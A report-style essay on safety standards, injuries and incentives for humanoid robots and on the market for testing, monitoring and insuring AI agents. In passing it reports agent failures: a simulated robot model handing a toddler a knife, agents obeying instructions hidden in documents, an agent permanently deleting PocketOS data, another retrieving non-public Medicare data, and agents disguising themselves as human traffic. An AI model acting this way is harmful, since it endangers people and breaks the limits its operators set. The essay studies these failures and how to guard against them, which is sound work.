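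The price of a humanoid is the least certain number. Unitree launched the G1 at about $16,000, and a robot at that price would pay for itself in five months if it could do the job, but the G1 can lift only a few kilograms. Industrial robots averaged about $31,000 each in 2024, if the record market value covers that year's 542,000 installations. An industrial robot also needs engineering work before it can do anything, but it is fast and reliable, so a humanoid has to beat both it and a human worker. Humanoids make the most sense for jobs that change too often to justify that engineering.

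Computing could cost more than the example allows. If recent progress continues, Playground expects the best system to finish 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. Compared with a person at $30 an hour, the robot would be cheaper only on tasks that take the person more than about 24 minutes.

### Why a humanoid needs new safety rules

A conventional robot arm has a simple safe state. If someone opens the gate in its fence, the controller stops the arm and can cut its power, and a brake on each joint holds it in place. A humanoid has to move its joints constantly to stay upright, so cutting its power can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

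Cutting power to a humanoid robot can make it fall, which can be dangerous. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres releases about 480 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from nearly five metres. Keeping the power on avoids the fall but leaves a possibly faulty robot able to move.

Factories can let people work next to some robot arms by limiting the force of a collision. The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 set limits for different parts of the body, such as 140 newtons when a robot presses against the chest and 280 newtons for a brief impact. Engineers can keep a light, slow arm within these limits, but they cannot easily do so for a falling humanoid.

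A new edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. The first part covers the robot, and the second covers the whole installation, including fences, grippers and the task. The new edition incorporates the earlier guidance on force limits, specifies how reliable safety functions must be and adds cybersecurity requirements. Under this edition, whether people can safely work alongside a robot depends on the whole installation rather than the robot alone, because even a gentle arm is dangerous if it holds a knife.

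The standard does not deal adequately with robots that fall over when they stop. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. ISO normally allows three years to develop a standard, which would mean publication around 2028. The drafters have to define a safe state for a machine that cannot safely just switch off. The robot might sit down, move away from people or grip something before its power is cut.

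AI models add another problem because safety engineers want a known, very low failure rate. A grade that robot makers commonly use for safety functions allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A learned model that succeeds 96% of the time falls far short of that, so an emergency stop cannot depend on one. Google DeepMind designs its robot models to stop when a person enters the work area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

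An AI model that gives safe answers in text may also still move a robot unsafely. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when answering questions but did much worse when controlling a simulated robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results do not predict how often this would happen in a home, but they show that a company could not establish a robot's safety by testing its AI model in conversation.

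### What regulators require and who pays

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standard for robots. It relies on employers' general duty to provide a workplace free of recognized serious hazards, and on its rules for guarding machines and cutting power during maintenance. ISO standards are voluntary, although inspectors, insurers and courts can use them as evidence of what a careful employer would do. An employer therefore needs no permit to use a humanoid robot, whereas a driverless taxi company in California needs several.

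European makers must assess the risks of a machine and declare that it meets the legal safety requirements before they sell it. A new EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning. That would cover a learned system that detects people and stops the robot, but not necessarily a model that sorts brackets.

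In most US states, an injured worker receives fixed benefits through the employer's insurance and generally cannot sue the employer. These benefits rarely cover the whole loss, so the employer usually doesn't bear the full harm of an injury. The worker can sue the robot's maker, so the maker has a stronger reason to prevent injuries than the employer, which decides how fast the robot works.

### Injuries in automated workplaces

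Robots usually make factories safer by taking over heavy and dangerous work. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues found in 2022 that a one-standard-deviation increase in a US area's exposure to industrial robots was associated with about 1.2 fewer workplace injuries per 100 workers. Layne, at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, identified 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. Many of the victims were maintaining the robots, which often requires going inside the safety fence.

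The evidence on warehouse injuries is more mixed. In 2020 the news organization Reveal obtained Amazon's internal records and found that serious injuries were about 50% more common in warehouses with robots than in those without. Amazon disputed this interpretation, saying it recorded injuries more thoroughly than other companies. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran later found that robots at Amazon's warehouses reduced severe injuries by about 40% but increased less severe ones by 77%.

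Part of the difference may come from definitions, since Reveal also counted injuries that only led to lighter duties. Both findings fit how the work changed. Robots bring shelves to the worker, who walks less but picks items faster and repeats the same movements all day. The added harm comes from the pace of work, so no standard for the robot's strength or speed would prevent it. Because these robots are not humanoids, their record is also of little use in judging the danger of a machine that can fall on someone.

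### The lawsuit against Figure

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges that Figure fired him in September, days after his most detailed safety complaints. According to the lawsuit, he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and one malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

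The complaint also alleges that Figure presented a safety plan to investors and then gutted it in the same month that the funding round closed. If this is true, investors asked about safety but could not make the company keep its promises once they had paid. Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his allegations in court.

Outsiders can learn little about the safety of humanoid robots before an accident. Driverless taxi companies in the US must report their crashes, but nobody requires humanoid makers to publish impact tests or near misses. A lawsuit by a dismissed employee illustrates this, though it is weak evidence of what happened inside the company, and the complaint does not establish that a robot injured anyone.

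### State money and private money

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total and about nine times as many as the US. Jane Heffner, president of the International Federation of Robotics, credits a national strategy that began ten years ago, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

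Policy probably explains only part of China's robot purchases. China has the world's largest manufacturing industry and a shrinking workforce, so its factories would have bought many robots anyway. Foreign suppliers' installations in China also grew by 27% in 2025, compared with 15% for Chinese suppliers, although the strategy stresses self-reliance.

In March 2025 China announced a state-backed fund that aims to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for robotics, AI and other advanced technology. Spread evenly, that is about $7 billion a year for all of these fields, half of what venture investors put into robotics companies worldwide in 2025. Local governments also support humanoids by subsidizing companies, buying robots and running training centres.

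In the US, private investors have made a few very large investments in humanoid makers, while China has many more companies. In November 2025, China's economic planning agency counted more than 150 humanoid makers and warned against a flood of similar products. Chinese makers can sell to public buyers before private demand exists, while American makers depend on investors to cover their losses. Public purchases and private investment both let companies sell humanoids before the robots save their users much labour.

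### Which came first, the sale or the standard?

| Safeguard | Start | Before or after the machines went to work? |
|---|---|---|
| First edition of ISO 10218 | 1992 | Three decades after Unimate |
| Force limits for arms that work beside people | 2016 | After such arms had gone on sale |
| Separate work area for Digit at GXO | 2024 | With the launch |
| ISO 25785-1 for balancing robots | Work began in 2025 | After Digit's first paid job |
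| EU checks on learned safety components | Due January 2027 | After the first humanoid pilots |

Robots have repeatedly gone on sale before the safety standard that covers them, but employers have usually kept them away from people in the meantime. Agility did the same with its humanoid robot, Digit. A fence provides much of the protection that the missing standard would, but it costs money and removes some of the benefit of a humanoid, which can work in spaces designed for people. Buyers will therefore have a commercial reason to remove the fence, and the standard will matter most when they do.

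In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid. Neither ISO 10218 nor the planned standard for industrial balancing robots covers consumer products, and homes lack the safety fences used around industrial robots. Warehouse employers have a legal duty to assess the danger to their workers, but a household robot may operate near children and visitors who had no part in buying it.

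## The market for testing, monitoring and insuring agents

Firms can buy safeguards for software agents, just as factories buy fences for robots. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) lists young companies that control what agents may do, monitor them while they run, or attack them to find weaknesses.

| Safeguard | What the buyer gets | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
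| Tests before release | Results from tasks designed to make the agent fail | The AI company for its model, the deploying firm for its own agent |
| Permission limits | Restrictions on the data and tools an agent can reach | The deploying firm, mostly in staff time |
| Live monitoring | Software that records actions and can block them | The deploying firm, by subscription |
| Incident response | Specialists who stop the damage and restore systems | Whoever suffered the damage, unless a contract or court shifts the bill |
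| Insurance | Money after a loss | The deploying firm or the seller of the agent |

The deploying firm pays for most testing, monitoring and insurance, so it has reason to buy only as much as the potential harm to itself justifies. The car rental companies hurt by the PocketOS deletion had no say in which safeguards PocketOS or its hosting company bought.

### Tests that disagree

Researchers published two safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents in 2023. By early 2026 there were 40, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026). The team ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement among the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), lower than the average of about 0.25 for four random rankings.

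The four benchmarks tested whether models carry out harmful requests, obey instructions hidden in documents or web pages, or break rules to reach a goal. A model can refuse harmful requests and still fall for hidden instructions, so the benchmarks can disagree without any of them being wrong. But the disagreement lets a seller advertise whichever result looks best. A buyer learns little from a general safety score and needs a test of the risks that apply to its own agent.

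### What the makers of agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what companies publish about 30 widely used agents. The researchers chose these from 95 candidates. Each agent had to plan and act with little supervision, be on public sale, handle general tasks without programming, and either attract wide interest or come from a major developer. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, but they did not test the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries and offered substantive comments on only four agents.

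Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56%.

| Kind of agent | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants that can use tools | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Agents that operate a web browser | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Platforms on which businesses build agents | 69 of 104 (66%) |

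Of the 30 products, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The others relied at most on evaluations of the underlying model, which miss failures that come from an agent's tools, memory and permissions. Developers published capability scores for nine of the 30, often without publishing anything on safety.

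The Index uses "none found" when there is no public information about a safeguard and "none" when its absence is confirmed. A company marked "none found" may still test its agent privately or show the results only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. HubSpot, for instance, hired a security firm to attack its agent platform but published neither the method nor the results.

Secrecy weakens the market for safeguards. A buyer who cannot tell a well-tested agent from a poorly tested one has no reason to pay more for the first, so its maker earns little from the extra testing. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market in 1970. People outside the sale, such as a patient whose claim an agent handles, know even less than the buyer.

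The Index cannot show whether disclosure is lower in some domains than in others, because it leaves out agents built for a single field, such as law, and agents that companies use only internally. It does show that platforms for businesses generally offer safety controls as optional modules, leaving customers responsible for switching them on.

### How much investors put into safeguards

Agent companies raised $5.99 billion in 213 rounds in 2025, according to *AI Startup Fundraising Landscape Q1 2026* (2026) by Moklabs, which builds agent products itself. That total is probably too low, because Anysphere alone, the maker of Cursor, raised $3.2 billion that year.

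For safeguards, Software Strategies Blog used Crunchbase data on Series A, B and C rounds, which follow a start-up's first "seed" funding. It counted 175 AI security companies that raised $8.5 billion in 2024 and 2025, but most of them sell other kinds of security, such as protection for company networks. Only 13 specialise in securing AI systems, and they raised $414 million. Even if they had raised all of it in 2025, it would equal 7% of the amount Moklabs counted for agents. The $414 million excludes seed rounds but includes a company that detects deepfakes and another that trains staff to recognise AI-written scams.

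In March 2026, Software Strategies Blog (2026) used a different definition and put the total for ten start-ups in "agentic AI security" at $3.6 billion, nearly nine times as much.

The 2026 figures for safeguards count deals rather than dollars. *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AI security made up close to 25% of US cybersecurity seed deals in the second quarter, and that all but one of the companies focused on agents. The share rose to more than a third in the third quarter, according to *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026). However, seed deals are small, and the number of them in cybersecurity fell in both quarters.

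Individual rounds give a rough idea of the dollars. Three companies that specialise in protecting agents raised $94 million between them:

- Straiker, which finds, tests and protects a firm's agents, raised $64 million in June (Dina, 2026, *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*).
- Rein Security raised $25 million in October (Orbach, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25 million Series A*).
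- Pretxt, which supervises agents as they work, had $5 million when it launched its product in November (Wheatley, 2026, *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*).

Sierra, which sells customer service agents, raised ten times as much in a single round in May. This comparison excludes Cyera, whose product protects company data from leaks, whether or not an agent causes them. *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In September 2026* (Whiting, 2026) lists Cyera under AI security, and including the $1 billion it raised in June and September would reverse the comparison.

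Venture funding totals also leave out safeguards that established companies buy or build. Cyera agreed in July to pay $1 billion for Oasis Security, and the identity company Okta announced a deal to buy Permiso two days later. Zorz describes both as purchases of agent security. Anthropic's automated review of actions in Claude Code, one of the most widely used safeguards, is not in any funding total.

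The evidence therefore suggests that money for safeguards is following money for agents, but with a delay and probably in much smaller amounts. That may still be enough. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under fairly broad assumptions, a firm should spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss from security breaches on preventing them. Whether firms spend enough depends on whose losses they count and who benefits from the spending.

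### When the market provides too little safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. His example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee, decides how much safety work to do itself, and competes for customers. Errors raise each firm's cost of serving a customer:

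*cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* measures how much errors cost the firm. The firm collects *k* training examples from its own work, and the provider collects *n* general ones. *ρ* is less than 1 because general examples fit any one firm's tasks less well than its own examples do. *β* determines how quickly more examples reduce errors.

In an invented example, each of 20 firms loses $1 million divided by the number of useful examples behind its agent. A firm's own examples cost $1 each, so it should collect them until the next one saves less than $1, which happens at 1,000 examples. The provider's examples cost 5 cents each. With *ρ* at 0.5, 10,000 of them are worth 100 of a firm's own.

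Each example the provider adds lets all 20 firms collect fewer of their own, but the provider recovers only part of that saving through its fees. Suppose it recovers half:

| | Provider's own choice | Cheapest for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's examples | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Each firm's own examples | 900 | 800 |
| Provider's spending | $500 | $2,000 |
| All 20 firms' spending | $18,000 | $16,000 |
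| Total spending | $18,500 | $18,000 |

Moving to the cheaper plan would cost the provider $1,500 and save the firms $2,000. The provider would recover only $1,000, so it stops at a quarter of the best amount. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately.

The agents are equally safe in both columns because each firm makes up the difference to 1,000, so the provider's shortfall only wastes money. It would cause more errors if firms relied entirely on the provider for safety. This is a realistic worry, since nearly all the agents in the Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and many customers of agent platforms may never switch on the optional controls.

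A firm with fewer costly errors can win customers from its rivals, so competition leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But more rivals also mean less profit for each firm, so less safety work is profitable. In the model, the provider invests less when it charges per token than when it sells subscriptions, because per-token fees discourage use and leave it with a smaller share of the gain.

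The largest limitation is that firms in the model respond only to the losses they bear themselves, and Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to customers from accidents. If each firm in the example paid for only 5% of the damage, like the insurer described earlier, it would aim for 224 useful examples instead of 1,000. Competition could then push firms to spend more than is best for their industry but still far less than is best for society. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, so the model suits an agent that gives wrong refund advice better than one that breaks into other companies' systems.

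Regulators can raise spending with larger fines, subsidies or minimum safety requirements. Very strict rules might lead firms to give up the technology or the provider to leave the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak rules could reduce investment, but Tsoy does not find this effect.

### What business insurance leaves out

Insurance could make firms take errors more seriously, because an insurer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to demand safeguards or charge more to firms that lack them. This incentive exists only if policies cover damage caused by agents.

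Many ordinary business policies were written without AI in mind, so insurers and policyholders may disagree about whether they cover a loss involving AI. Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors from lawsuits.

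Software providers' contracts often disclaim responsibility for the wider consequences of a failure, as Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. The paper argues that firms keep people in the approval process partly so that somebody is accountable when an agent makes a costly mistake.

Specialist insurance for AI is growing from a small base. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. An agent whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% could trigger a payment, but one that kept making errors at the expected rate would not, even if a single error were expensive. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year with $15 million, combines insurance with an audit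 of the agent against a safety standard.

Demand for insurance also depends on whether victims can identify whom to sue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law must be able to tie each action by an agent to a person or firm before it can hold anyone responsible. Only seven of the 30 agents in the Index have stable, published details that websites can use to verify their visits, and six present themselves as ordinary human web traffic.

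### The price of one database job

Xu and colleagues propose pricing each task from a record of the agent's actions. The same model can do far more harm in a bank than in a test environment, so a single price per product would overcharge careful customers and undercharge risky ones.

Their method gives every action an *irreversibility weight* from 0 to 1:

| Action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reading, searching or a trial run | 0.00 |
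| Editing a file that keeps its earlier versions | 0.10 |
| Adding to a database that can be rolled back | 0.20 |
| Deleting something that can be restored | 0.70 |
| Sending an email | 0.80 |
| Completing a payment | 0.90 |
| Deleting something permanently | 1.00 |

The weight multiplies an average of four other scores: how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent is, when the action comes in the task, and how clearly the records would tie any damage to the agent.

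In the worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then converts a company's live database. Of its ten actions, seven only read files or check results, one runs tests, one edits the program, and one converts the database without a trial run. The conversion has an irreversibility weight of 0.90 and an average of 0.69 on the other four scores, for a risk score of 0.62. The edit scores 0.08, and the other eight actions score zero.

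The method gives 60% of the weight to the average action, which scores 0.07, and 40% to the worst, which scores 0.62. The total is 0.29, and a formula converts this into a 22.1% chance of a loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium adds 5% to the expected loss, then 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which is $18,327, and a $50 fee:

*1.05 × 6,453 + 0.3 × 18,327 + 50 = $12,324*

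A company would not pay $12,324 to insure an ordinary database job, because cheaper precautions exist. If it could roll the conversion back, the conversion's weight would fall to about 0.20 and the expected loss to about $2,040. The records can also trigger a check. Under the limits that Xu and colleagues suggest, the system would stop the agent just before the conversion, when a review would cost about $80 for a typical software company in their data.

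Insurance moves a loss to someone else but does not prevent it. In 1,000 real records of coding agents, more accurate premiums alone left the worst losses unchanged. Using the scores behind those premiums to decide when to intervene cut the worst losses by 72%, with 18.8% of tasks reviewed.

The prices are much less certain. In a test on 5,000 coding records, the score rated a failed task as riskier than a successful one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The dollar amounts come from public incidents and assumptions, because insurers have no history of claims for agents. The score also gives reading a weight of zero, although reading can do harm. For example, when OpenAI's agent retrieved non-public data from Australia's Medicare portal, the retrieval itself would have added nothing to the score.

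Insurers would also struggle to stay solvent. In simulations that used the example's 30% charge for the worst cases, premiums covered claims and administrative costs only 24% of the time. A charge of 100% raised this to 80%, but would increase the premium for the database job to $25,153, or 86% of the amount at stake. One faulty update to a shared model could also cause claims from thousands of customers at once. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need limits on payouts, insurance of their own, or a government guarantee for such events. They think only agents with a narrow, defined job are insurable.

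### Do safeguards have to wait for failures?

Developers can reply that nobody can design good safeguards until real use reveals what goes wrong. Gans's model of learning by doing supports this up to a point, and so does the experience of monitoring companies, which need records of agents at work to learn which actions to flag. Rein Security reports that its revenue has grown eightfold since January and that it now protects thousands of agents, so its product is improving with data that did not exist two years ago.

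The reply works poorly for permission limits. The advice to give a program only the access it needs dates from the 1970s, and following it would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and calls for stronger incentives for developers to use them.

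| Safeguard | Start | Before or after autonomous use? |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting a program's access to what it needs | 1970s | Before, but often not applied |
| Safety benchmarks for agents | Two in 2023, with the fastest growth in 2025 | Alongside |
| Noma's security platform for agents | On sale by 2025 | Before the PocketOS deletion |
| Optional AI exclusions in standard US liability policies | January 2026 | After |
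| Pretxt's live supervision | November 2026 | After |

Companies were selling protection for agents before some of the best-known failures. Noma, one of the sellers, raised $100 million in 2025. Such a product might not have saved PocketOS, because the deletion took nine seconds, but many firms had not bought any. The small amount of harm that failures did to the firms themselves explains this better than a lack of knowledge does.

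Companies also can't learn from real use of their agents unless someone records it. Twelve of the 30 agents in the Index had no documented monitoring of use, or only a warning when users reached their usage limit. Customers of those agents might repeat one another's mistakes without anyone noticing the pattern.

Developers' case for learning from use is strongest in insurance, because insurers need claims data to set accurate prices. But insurers get that data only by selling cover, so each policy that excludes AI removes a source of the data that would make AI insurable.
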